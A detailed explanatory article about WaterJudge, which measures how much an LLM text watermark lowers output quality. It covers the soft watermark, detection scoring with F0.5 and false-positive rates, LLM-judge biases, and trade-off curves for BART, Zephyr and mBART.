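# WaterJudge: measuring how much text quality an LLM watermark costs

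## The watermark WaterJudge tests and how its detectability is scored

WaterJudge measures how much quality a text loses when a language model writes it with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise the model's output. Piotr Molenda, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales of the University of Cambridge introduced the method in *WaterJudge* (Findings of NAACL, 2024). They ran several models at many watermark strengths and plotted each strength by how well a detector separates watermarked from unwatermarked text and how often a second language model prefers the watermarked version.

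The trade-off matters to anyone who has to choose a watermark's strength. To comply with the EU AI Act, Anthropic watermarks the text written by Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A provider in that position wants a detectable watermark that readers can't notice.

Before WaterJudge, researchers who proposed watermarks paid much more attention to detection than to quality. Where they measured quality at all, they mostly reported perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To compute perplexity, one runs a model over a finished text, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next,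 averages −ln p over the text, and raises e to that average. A perplexity of 4 means that the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is a poor measure of writing quality. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger model to score a smaller model's output. In three of the four sample texts it prints, the watermarked version has lower perplexity than the unwatermarked one. The lowest score, 1.04, belongs to a near-copy of an existing sports article. These samples are hand-picked, but they show how perplexity can favour predictable text. The other common measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so they penalise a good paraphrase. Molenda and colleagues call all three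 measures "simplistic heuristics".

### The soft watermark

WaterJudge tests a single scheme, the soft watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It acts on the logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token. Normally a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to each logit and divides by the sum, so that token k gets

p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(i)).

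The watermark changes the logits just before this step. The generator hashes the previous token, using a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share g of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The generator then adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token. That token determines the next split, and the process repeats until the text ends. Each pair of values for g and δ is one watermark setting. Molenda and colleagues tried values of g from 0.001 to 0.9 and of δ from 0.5 to 8.

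Suppose a model summarising a snooker report has written "to reach the" and there are four possible continuations. With g = 0.5, the random split happens to put two of them on each list.

| Next token | List | No watermark | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| final | red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| last | green | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| next | green | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| quarter | red | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
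| Green tokens together | | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

If the green tokens have a total probability of G before the bias, they have G·e^δ / (G·e^δ + 1 − G) after it. The bias shifts probability from red tokens to green ones but keeps the proportions within each list, so "last" remains one and a half times as likely as "next". At δ = 2, the model's first choice, "final", still appears about one time in ten. At δ = 4 it almost never appears, and the model has to use other wording. Since half the vocabulary is red at every step, a strong watermark repeatedly forces the model to make such changes.

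The bias has much less effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. After "Barack", the token "Obama" might have a probability of 0.99. If "Obama" is red, a bias of 2 raises the green share only from 0.01 to about 0.07, so the model still writes "Obama" 93 times in 100. This is why the watermark is called "soft". In the hard version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe first, the generator may never use a red token and so could not write the name. But a token that the bias cannot change gives no evidence of the watermark, so the watermark is harder to detect in predictable text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the texts their detector missed were mostly of this kind, such as memorised passages and templated dates. Across their 200-token samples at g = 0.5 and δ = 2, an average of about 80% of tokens were green, below the 88% that the even split in the table would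 give.

A large enough bias overrides even a near-certain next word. At δ = 8, the top of WaterJudge's range, the green share in the "Obama" case rises to 0.97, so the model will nearly always write something other than "Obama".

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a constant to the logits of green tokens is optimal when damage is measured at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original probabilities (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). No other rule gets more green tokens for the same divergence, though this result depends on the measure of damage. Distortion-free watermarks, which leave the probabilities unchanged when averaged over the secret key, satisfy a different constraint.

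### Counting green tokens

The detector needs the tokenizer and the hash function (with its key, if the provider keeps one), but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and checks whether the token there is on it. Molenda and colleagues score a text by its fraction of green tokens. Unwatermarked text should score around g by chance, and watermarked text should score higher.

The fraction of green tokens in an unwatermarked text varies by chance, and it varies more in shorter texts. If each of N tokens is green with probability g, independently of the others, the fraction has a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)/N), so quadrupling the length halves the standard deviation. The summaries and translations from two of WaterJudge's three models were usually 60–80 tokens long. For 70 tokens at g = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so roughly one unwatermarked text in twenty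 will have a green fraction outside the range from 0.38 to 0.62.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues express the same thing as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds its expected value, and flag a text when z is above 4. In theory, unwatermarked text passes this threshold by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A 70-token text needs 52 green tokens to pass it. Their follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), gives the number of tokens a detector needs to reach a given z. If green tokens appear a fraction ε more often than expected by chance, that number is z²(1 − g)/(ε²g). For z = 4 and g = 0.5, a detector needs about 28 tokens when the green share is 0.88, and 400 when it is 0.6, which a weak bias or very predictable text might produce.

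WaterJudge works with texts that are very short by current standards. According to the United Nations University, the EU's code on marking AI output leaves out passages of fewer than 200 tokens. Rijo reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) that, at 200 tokens, OpenAI's text watermark is detected in about 80% of passages with a false-positive target of 1%. Because the translations are single sentences, Molenda and colleagues scored them in groups of three to reach a workable length.

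Length also causes a complication, which WaterJudge describes in an appendix. A model ends its text by producing a special end marker, usually after a full stop. If that marker is on the red list that follows a full stop, a strong bias makes the model less likely to stop, and the text runs on. The extra tokens make the watermark easier to detect. The effect is small at moderate settings, but longer texts account for part of the detectability at extreme ones.

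### Precision, recall and F0.5

A detector needs a threshold, a green fraction above which it flags a text. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really carry the watermark. Recall is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. Raising the threshold usually improves the first and always risks the second. Molenda and colleagues combine the two, P and R, in a weighted harmonic mean:

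F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R).

The subscript in F0.5 sets the weighting between precision and recall, and 0.5 favours precision. A detector with precision 0.9 and recall 0.6 scores 0.82, while one with the values swapped scores 0.64. In the formula, each false alarm counts four times as much as a miss. For every watermark setting, WaterJudge tries all thresholds and reports the highest F0.5 as the detectability score.

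The lowest F0.5 score any setting should get is about 0.556, however faint the watermark. Each summary with a watermark has a counterpart without one, so a detector that flags everything has precision 0.5 and recall 1, which gives an F0.5 of 0.625/1.125, or 0.556. The best threshold can never do worse than this. Molenda and colleagues describe detectability as "starting from F0.5 = 0.5", but 0.5 is the precision of the flag-everything detector, not its F0.5. This mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but readers need the correct minimum to see that a score of 0.6 is barely better than having no detector.

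They also choose the threshold on the very texts that they then score. With one threshold and some two thousand texts this probably flatters the result only a little. I would be more wary of another consequence,

 which is that the best threshold shifts from one setting to the next, and the false-positive rate (the share of unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags) shifts with it. An F0.5 of 0.90 can mean that the detector catches 90% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It can equally mean that it catches 70% and wrongly flags about 2%. A school or a publisher would care a great deal which of the two it had bought.

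### False alarms

The usual remedy is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate first, find the threshold that gives this rate on a separate set of unwatermarked texts, and then count how many watermarked texts score above it. *SemField* (2026), for example, sets the threshold for a 1% rate on 10,000 unwatermarked documents and tests it, unchanged, on 2,000 new ones. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026), which still uses the soft watermark, also calibrates on unwatermarked text and reports detection at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

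WaterJudge's data could not support rates much lower than that. At the strongest settings F0.5 reaches 1, which Molenda and colleagues describe as perfect separation. For summarization, this means there were no false alarms among 1,024 unwatermarked texts, which shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Because of rounding, a score printed as 1.00 is also consistent with up to six false alarms. In *TANGO* (2026), a test of a different watermark, 500 texts without a false alarm gave an upper bound of 0.74%.

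In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a million checks on Wikipedia passages and found far more false positives than the z-score predicts. Earlier work had checked only about 500 texts. Repetition was a main cause. The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so a list full of identical line breaks can contain many green tokens without a watermark. One ordinary passage had a theoretical false-positive probability of 10⁻²¹. Counting each repeated sequence once and replacing the z-score with an exact test brought the observed rates close to the predicted ones for nearly all the variants they tried. WaterJudge sets its thresholds from data rather than from the theoretical rate, but its formula counts every token, including repeats.

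WaterJudge's unwatermarked texts all come from the same models as the watermarked ones, so its detection test can't show how often the detector would wrongly flag human writing. That rate matters because the people at risk of a false accusation are those who write their own texts. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which used a different watermark, a threshold that flagged about 0.9% of one model's own unwatermarked text flagged 4.7% of human text. Whether the soft watermark shows a gap of that size on summaries is an open question.

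Precision also depends on how common watermarked text is. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, give an example in which one document in a thousand is watermarked, and the detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Among a million documents, it finds 900 watermarked ones and raises 999 false alarms, a precision of 47.4%. On a balanced set like WaterJudge's, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%, and its F0.5 would be 0.98 instead of 0.52. This difference matters little for comparing settings of one watermark on one set of texts, which is what Molenda and colleagues built the score for, but F0.5 on a balanced set greatly overstates how well a detector would perform in use.

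WaterJudge uses F0.5 instead of the more common F1 "to safeguard against false positives". According to its ethics statement, however, false negatives may lead to people "being unfairly charged for using AIs" over text they wrote themselves. That harm comes from false positives, since a false negative is a watermarked text that the detector misses. The calibration scheme in *Watermarking* (2026) also treats false positives as the more serious error, allowing a rate of 1% for them and 10% for false negatives.

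## How a language model scores the loss of quality

Molenda and colleagues measure quality by comparative assessment, which means prompting a language model to choose the better of two texts. They use FLAN-T5 3B, an open model from 2022 with three billion parameters, trained to follow written instructions. For summaries, the prompt contains the original article, Summary A and Summary B, and the question of which one summarises the passage better. Both summaries were generated by the same model from the same article, but only one has the watermark. For translations, a German sentence replaces the article.

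Molenda and colleagues compare two texts using the probabilities the judge gives to the answers "Text A" and "Text B", rather than a written opinion. In their worked example, the text of interest comes first, as Text A. The judge gives 0.6 to "Text A", 0.2 to "Text B", and the remaining 0.2 to other words. Dividing by the total for the two answers gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They then swap the texts, so the text of interest is Text B. It gets 0.4 and the other text gets 0.1, so its share is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. They take the average of the two results, 0.775, as the probability that the text of interest is better.

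The judge's prompt can hold 1,024 tokens. When an article is too long to fit, Molenda and colleagues cut its end to keep both summaries whole, so the judge can't check the summaries against the missing part. They also tried asking about fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance separately, but with simple prompts the judge could not reliably tell these qualities apart. They therefore ask only about overall quality, so the result doesn't distinguish a clumsy summary from a false one.

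### The quality score

The quality score of a watermark setting is the average of these probabilities over all N source texts:

quality score = (1/N) · Σ P(watermarked text i is better than unwatermarked text i, given source text i).

N is 1,024 for summaries and 3,072 for translations. On a single graphics card, judging one setting takes six minutes for summaries and ten for translations, which is fast enough to repeat for dozens of settings.

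The highest score should be about 0.5. If the watermark is so weak that the two texts are identical, the judge gives the first position some probability p, whichever text is there. The watermarked text then gets p in one order and 1 − p in the other, which average to 0.5 for any p. A stronger watermark restricts the choice of words more, so the score should fall. The formula allows a score above 0.5, which would mean that the judge preferred the watermarked texts overall, but Molenda and colleagues found that the scores level off near 0.5.

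The score compares a model's watermarked text only with the same model's unwatermarked text, so a poor summariser and an excellent one both score 0.5 if their watermarks are faint. Someone choosing between two models needs a separate measure of how good each model's unwatermarked text is.

An average can also hide how the damage is spread. A score of 0.44 could mean that the judge rates every watermarked text slightly worse than its unwatermarked version, or that 85% of the texts are unharmed and score 0.5 while the other 15% are badly damaged and score only 0.1. A news site would probably find the second case much worse.

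What a score means also depends on the judge. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) gave four language models the same 16,560 comparisons, with each pair in both orders, and the models differed most in how readily they picked a winner. A more decisive judge than FLAN-T5 would probably score damaged text further below 0.5.

Chance has less effect on the scores. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.016 for 1,024 pairs and 0.009 for 3,072 translations. When Molenda and colleagues repeated some summarization settings with three different random seeds for the green list, the scores differed by at most 0.01 at δ = 3 and 0.02 at δ = 6.

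### Why pairs instead of marks out of ten

A simpler method would be to ask the judge to score each text separately. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2024) tested this against comparing texts in pairs and found that models of moderate size do much better with pairs. Two of the three also co-wrote WaterJudge.

In one test, Liusie and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people had rated for four qualities. For each article, they ranked the summaries by the judge's verdicts and computed the Spearman correlation with the human ranking. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

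| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 3B, mark from 1 to 10 | 0.145 | 0.198 | 0.039 | 0.152 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, detailed marking prompt (G-Eval) | 0.105 | 0.291 | 0.098 | 0.238 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, pairs | 0.512 | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.448 |
| ChatGPT, direct marks | 0.451 | 0.432 | 0.380 | 0.439 |

FLAN-T5 3B is almost useless when asked to score summaries. When it compares pairs instead, it ranks them better than the scores of ChatGPT, a far larger model, on three of the four qualities. FLAN-T5's rankings use all 240 ordered comparisons among an article's 16 summaries, whereas WaterJudge makes only two comparisons per article. Using fewer comparisons reduces accuracy only slightly. On coherence, the judge agrees with people about which of two summaries is better 68% of the time when it compares only those two, and 71% of the time when it uses the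 full set of comparisons.

An error rate of about three in ten is high for a single text, but over a thousand texts the errors cancel if they fall equally on both sides. The main concern for WaterJudge is therefore systematic error by the judge.

The method can also fail when the judge model can't interpret the task. In another test, FLAN-T5 3B judged how well sentences expressed a set of database entries. When it compared two sentences, it chose the first more than 85% of the time, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.128. The correlation was 0.385 when it gave each sentence a mark instead.

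### Position bias

On SummEval, FLAN-T5 3B instead favored the second summary, choosing the first in only 37% to 47% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged and the wording of the prompt. An unbiased judge would choose the first in exactly half, because every pair appears in both orders. The larger FLAN-T5 11B was much more biased, choosing the first summary only 13% to 26% of the time, which may explain why it did no better than the smaller model overall.

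Averaging over both orders corrects the position bias. Liusie reports in his doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Mitigating Classification Bias for Text-based Foundation Models* (2024), that averaging raised the share of pairs FLAN-T5 3B judged correctly by 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. For coherence, the share rose from 69.2% to 71.7%.

Averaging over both orders can't correct a very strong position bias. If a judge always picks the first text, every pair averages to 0.5, whatever the quality of the texts. Suppose an unbiased judge would give a watermarked text 0.30, and a biased one multiplies the odds of whichever text comes first by 20. The watermarked text then gets 0.90 in first place and 0.02 in second, an average of 0.46, which hides most of the loss in quality. The bias of FLAN-T5 3B is far smaller. Liusie found that swapping the order changed its probabilities for coherence by 0.20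 on average, which for evenly matched texts corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.5. With that factor, the watermarked text would score 0.31. Position bias is therefore unlikely to distort WaterJudge's scores much, as long as FLAN-T5 behaves on watermarked text roughly as it does on SummEval.

### Agreement with other automatic measures

Molenda and colleagues checked the quality score against two specialised measures. UniEval is a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary's coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and they averaged its four scores. COMET is a neural network for rating translations. Across the watermark settings, the quality score had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with UniEval and 0.988 with COMET, compared with 0.922 and 0.940 for perplexity.

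Someone choosing between neighbouring settings would notice the difference between Spearman correlations of 0.986 and 0.922. At 0.986, a setting's place in one ranking typically differs from its place in the other by about 5% of the length of the list, compared with about 11% at 0.922. Among 50 settings, that means being two or three places off rather than nearly six.

ROUGE and BLEU, which measure word overlap, did much worse. When Molenda and colleagues redrew their plots with these measures, the trade-off between quality and detectability was no longer visible. The ROUGE curves seemed to follow summary length, and the researchers found little explanation for the BLEU curves.

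The comparison is good evidence that the quality score puts whole settings in a sensible order. It is much weaker evidence that the judge can assess a single watermarked text, because every point in the correlation is an average over a thousand texts or more, and averages are easier to rank. When Liusie and colleagues asked Llama2-chat-7B to mark podcast summaries, its marks had a correlation with human ratings of 0.885 across the summarising systems, but only 0.026 across the individual summaries of a podcast. For this reason, Liusie uses correlations for individual texts in his thesis, where he notes that correlations for whole systems are often near 1.

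The task is also easier because the settings range from watermarks that hardly change the text to ones that produce gibberish, which any reasonable measure will rank last. Even perplexity has a correlation above 0.92. A provider would choose among the mild settings, where the differences in quality are small, and a measure can rank these poorly yet still have a high correlation over the whole range.

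UniEval and COMET are also automatic, and Molenda and colleagues report no human ratings of watermarked text. On SummEval, one version of UniEval has correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with human ratings, so it is only a moderate guide to the quality of single summaries. On the database task, which it wasn't trained for, the correlations fall to 0.22 for fluency and 0.16 for grammar. Heavily watermarked summaries may be just as unfamiliar to it. UniEval and FLAN-T5 also both derive from T5 and could share its weaknesses. The agreement with COMET is more reassuring on this point, since COMET comes from a different line of models.

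### Do comparisons amplify a judge's biases?

A language model may prefer a text because it is long or sounds confident, and there is evidence that showing it two texts at once makes this worse. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had several models judge pairs of texts, either by scoring each text separately, with the higher score winning, or by seeing both and choosing one. The pairs came from two datasets with known human preferences. In LLMBar-Adversarial, one answer follows the instruction, and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. MT-Bench consists of ordinary answers from various models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

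| Judge | LLMBar-Adversarial, separate marks | LLMBar-Adversarial, pairs | MT-Bench, separate marks | MT-Bench, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On the deceptive pairs, comparing the two answers made every judge less accurate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them, the judge's written explanation correctly described the flaw in the worse answer.

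Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar effect by rewriting answers. They took the answer that a judge had rejected, made it more assertive, long-winded or flattering, and asked the judge again. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, and in 9% when they scored each one separately. The larger judge was no more resistant, as the rate for pairs was 33% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 38% for one with 70 billion.

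The MT-Bench columns count against this objection, since all four judges did better comparing pairs on ordinary answers. MT-Bench allows ties, which could put separate marks at a disadvantage, but Jeong and colleagues found the same on a set without ties, where comparing pairs was better by 4 to 12 percentage points. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested on MT-Bench, which did about 13 points worse with pairs even there. FLAN-T5 3B is smaller still, but it gained a great deal from comparing on SummEval.

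The strength of the objection therefore depends on what kind of text a watermark produces. Watermarked text is like ordinary text in most respects. The same model writes both texts in a WaterJudge pair for the same task, and the split into green and red tokens is pseudorandom, so the watermark does not systematically favor words that a judge happens to like. It can still change the text in ways that matter to a biased judge, most likely by making the wording less predictable.

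*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that language models favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If FLAN-T5 shares this tendency, it will penalise watermarked text for unusual but acceptable words, and the score will overstate the loss of quality that a reader would notice. The score would then partly measure perplexity, the measure WaterJudge was meant to improve on.

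Molenda and colleagues say their method may be weakened by self-enhancement bias, a model's preference for its own output. FLAN-T5 wrote none of the texts it judged, and both texts in a pair come from the same model, so a preference for a particular model's style should largely cancel out, though a preference for familiar wording would not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour text from their own model family, and that accounting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced this effect by 61%. Some of that reduction may reflect quality rather than bias, because predictable text may also be better.

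If a judge gives longer texts higher scores, it would understate the damage when a strong watermark makes a text run on. Molenda and colleagues found that the extra length affected ROUGE but didn't necessarily lower the judge's quality score. They list sensitivity to length and prompt wording for further study.

The closest parallel to the deceptive pairs is a fluent summary with a wrong fact, such as the wrong tournament name. A watermark can cause this when the right word is red and a plausible wrong one is green. FLAN-T5 3B has some ability to catch such errors. When asked which of two summaries was more consistent with the article, it chose correctly in 82% of pairs in the tests by Liusie and colleagues, its best result on the four qualities. But WaterJudge uses the model to compare overall quality, where good style could outweigh a factual error.

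Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy that would fit into WaterJudge. The judge first writes a separate assessment of each text, then compares the texts with both assessments available. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the deceptive pairs from 49% to 71% and changed the MT-Bench results of the four GPT models by no more than about three points. The method takes longer because the judge has to write a paragraph about every text.

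### One judge or several

WaterJudge relies on one small judge, FLAN-T5, and later work from the same Cambridge department shows how much the choice of judge matters. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with up to nine billion parameters on SummEval, though not FLAN-T5. They ranked summaries by average preference probability, as WaterJudge ranks watermark settings. The correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities, ranged from 0.18 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.47 for Gemma-2-9B.

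The judges also contradicted themselves. A judge might prefer text A to B, B to C, and C to A, which makes it impossible to rank the three. WaterJudge compares each watermarked text only with its unwatermarked counterpart, so its comparisons can't form such a cycle or reveal that a judge is unreliable in this way. Comparing some watermarked texts directly with each other would test for this.

Qian and colleagues use these inconsistencies to decide how far to trust each judge. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is

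P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)) / σ(k))),

where s is the quality of a text and σ(k) describes the judge. A large σ(k) means that the judge's probabilities stay near 0.5 even when the texts differ greatly in quality, so its verdicts count for less. The method estimates all the values of s and σ together from the comparisons, without any human ratings. The judges it trusted most tended to be those with the fewest cycles, and they also tended to agree best with people.

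With this weighting, the eight judges together reached a correlation of 0.505 on SummEval, compared with 0.452 when Qian and colleagues simply averaged their probabilities. Gemma-2-9B alone, using a similar ranking model, reached 0.504, so the jury's main advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance which judge is best. Like WaterJudge, the method needs access to token probabilities, which rules out many closed models. It also can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, such as favoring long answers or, with watermarks, predictable wording. Detecting such a bias would require human ratings.

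## The trade-off curves for summarization and translation

Molenda and colleagues ran WaterJudge on three models. BART (0.4 billion parameters) was trained specifically to summarise news, while Zephyr-7B (7.2 billion) is a general chat model that was prompted to summarise. Both summarised the same 1,024 BBC news articles from the XSum dataset. The third model, mBART (0.6 billion), is a relative of BART that handles 50 languages, and it translated 3,072 German sentences into English. Each model wrote every text once without a watermark and once at each combination of g (0.001 to 0.9) and δ (0.5 to 8).

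For translation, the judge compares single sentences, while the detector scores them in groups of three. Each point on the mBART plot therefore combines the quality of one sentence with the detectability of three. A single sentence would give the detector about a third of the tokens, so the z-score for the same share of green tokens would be lower by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

The experiment takes longer with larger models. On one Tesla V100S graphics card, producing the texts for one setting takes 5 minutes with BART, 12 with mBART and 40 with Zephyr. Adding the judge's time brings the totals to 11, 22 and 46 minutes. A grid of 50 settings would take about nine hours for BART and 38 for Zephyr.

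### The shape of the curves

Each plot has the quality score on the horizontal axis and F0.5 on the vertical axis. The faintest watermarks are at the bottom right, where quality is near 0.5 and the detector does little better than flagging everything. As the watermark gets stronger, the points rise and move left. Once F0.5 reaches 1, the points can only move left, because a stronger bias still damages the text but can't raise F0.5. The settings worth considering are those with F0.5 just below 1.

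Zephyr's points rise almost vertically near a quality of 0.5, so its watermark becomes fairly easy to detect before the judge's quality score drops much. BART loses quality much sooner. At the most extreme settings, its score falls to 0.28, compared with 0.44 for Zephyr. The mBART curve looks more like BART's, with a steep loss of quality under strong watermarks.

Molenda and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. Zephyr has 18 times as many parameters as BART and probably has a better model of the task, so its text loses less quality when the watermark restricts its choice of words. This is plausible, but a comparison of three systems can't isolate the effect of size. Zephyr also differs from BART in architecture, training and the length of its summaries, and the other small model was tested on a different task.

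Two other studies give the explanation some support. *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2023) measured how much of its above-chance performance a model keeps after watermarking. With the soft watermark, LLaMA 7B kept 92% on average over nine tasks and LLaMA 13B kept 94%. The newer LLaMA2 7B kept 93%, so the better model seems to lose less even at the same size. But the differences are small, and on two reading-comprehension tasks the 13B model lost more than the 7B one.

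In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models from four families rephrase passages from Dickens while adding a watermark. At a given watermark strength, the larger models in each family wrote more natural text, as measured by another model's predictions. Larger models may also write better without a watermark, and this measure doesn't correct for that. The larger models also struggled to reach high watermark strengths. They put more probability on their top choice for the next token, so the watermark changes their choices less often. This preserves the quality of the text but makes the watermark harder to detect.

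### Choosing a setting

A user of the curves is meant to decide how much detectability they need, then choose the setting that provides it with the least loss of quality. Molenda and colleagues report scores for five combinations of model and setting, which is enough to try this.

| Model | g | δ | F0.5 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.5 | 4 | 0.988 | 0.450 |
| BART | 0.7 | 6 | 0.996 | 0.434 |
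| BART | 0.1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.336 |
| Zephyr | 0.5 | 4 | 0.984 | 0.491 |
| Zephyr | 0.1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.438 |

Someone who wants BART to reach an F0.5 of 0.98 should use g = 0.5 and δ = 4. Reaching 0.99 takes g = 0.7 and δ = 6, which lowers quality by a further 0.016. Using g = 0.1 and δ = 8 makes little sense for BART, since it raises F0.5 by 0.004 and lowers quality by almost 0.1.

The difference in detection between the two sensible settings is larger than it looks from their F0.5 scores. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.988 means about 12 false alarms among the 1,024 unwatermarked summaries, and 0.996 means about 4. The difference in quality is no larger than changing the random seed can cause at δ = 6. On these numbers I'd lean towards the stronger setting for BART if false alarms are a serious problem, though neither is clearly better.

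The decision is easier for Zephyr. At g = 0.5 and δ = 4, Zephyr's quality score is only 0.009 below 0.5, compared with 0.050 below for BART, and its watermark is nearly as easy to detect as BART's. A provider who tuned the watermark on BART would greatly overestimate the loss of quality with Zephyr.

### What the scores mean in a real summary

The published examples all summarise one article about the snooker player John Higgins, who had beaten Kyren Wilson 13–6 to reach the World Championship semi-final for the first time since winning the title in 2011. BART's unwatermarked summary gets this right.

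At g = 0.7 and δ = 6, BART generates a summary in which Higgins won "in the quarter-finals at the World Cup". The tournament name is wrong, but the rest is accurate and reads well, so a reader who doesn't follow snooker would have no reason to doubt it. At g = 0.5 and δ = 4, which has the better average score, the summary names no tournament but calls Higgins a "Scottishman" and describes him as "heading to final" when he still has a semi-final to play. The first summary's error is more serious, although its English is better. A provider can't tell from the 0.016 difference between the average scores which kind of damage to expect.

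At g = 0.1 and δ = 8, BART's summary begins "Bobbyiggins into first semifinal since picking off David Higgins 11 years ago". It later gives Kyren Wilson's name as "KYRN WEIRD", followed by a string of numbers. Yet the average quality score at this setting is 0.336, so the judge gives the watermarked text, on average, about a one-in-three chance of being the better summary.

The scale is therefore compressed, so small drops matter more than they seem to. If 0.5 stands for no loss and 0.336 for text like this, a score of 0.450 is 30% of the way down, and 0.434 is 40%. These percentages are rough, because 0.336 is an average over 1,024 summaries and some of them may be much better than the printed one.

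Zephyr's summary at the same extreme setting is still readable. The wording is stilted (Higgins will "confront" his next opponent) and one quotation is mangled, but the summary correctly reports the match, score and year. Molenda and colleagues note that strong watermarks can make a model invent or repeat text endlessly, and that this is harder to trigger in larger models.

The quality score measures how much worse the watermark makes a model's output, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that a summary is correct. Zephyr's summary at g = 0.5 and δ = 4, where the average score is 0.491, says that Higgins is aiming for his fourth title, although he had already won four. Zephyr's unwatermarked summary also wrongly calls this his first semi-final "in a decade", when only six years had passed.

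### Random seeds and texts that don't end

The main experiments use one seed for the green lists, so an unlucky split of the vocabulary could have distorted the results. The most likely cause would be the end marker, because texts continue too long when it is on the red list after a full stop.

Suppose a model would end its text after a full stop with probability 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is split evenly between green and red tokens. If the end marker is red, a bias of 3 lowers its probability to 0.46, and a bias of 8 lowers it to less than 0.01.

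In WaterJudge, every smaller green list is a subset of the larger ones, so a token that is green at one list size stays green at all larger sizes. For BART and mBART, the end marker is red when the list size g is below 0.4, and texts with a high bias become much longer. This effect fades at g = 0.001 or less, because with so few green tokens the model often has to use red ones, which can include the end marker. For Zephyr, the marker is red at nearly every list size, but the texts grow less than those of the smaller models.

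Molenda and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating ten BART settings with three seeds picked to differ as much as possible. With seed 1 the end marker is never green after a full stop, with seed 2 it is green when g exceeds 0.4, and with seed 3 it is always green. The table gives the range over the three seeds.

| g | δ | F0.5 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.44 |
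| 0.5 | 3 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.43–0.44 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.45–0.46 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.28–0.29 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33–0.35 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.39–0.40 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.12–0.15 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.15–0.16 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.19–0.23 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.28–0.31 |

Quality hardly depends on the seed until δ reaches 9, which is beyond the range of the main experiments. Detectability varies more, with seeds differing by up to 0.04 in F0.5 at δ = 3. Seed 1, which produces the longest texts, has or ties for the highest score in every row. The differences are small relative to the whole curve but large for someone choosing between settings that score 0.86 and 0.90. Exempting the end marker from the red list would be a simple fix.

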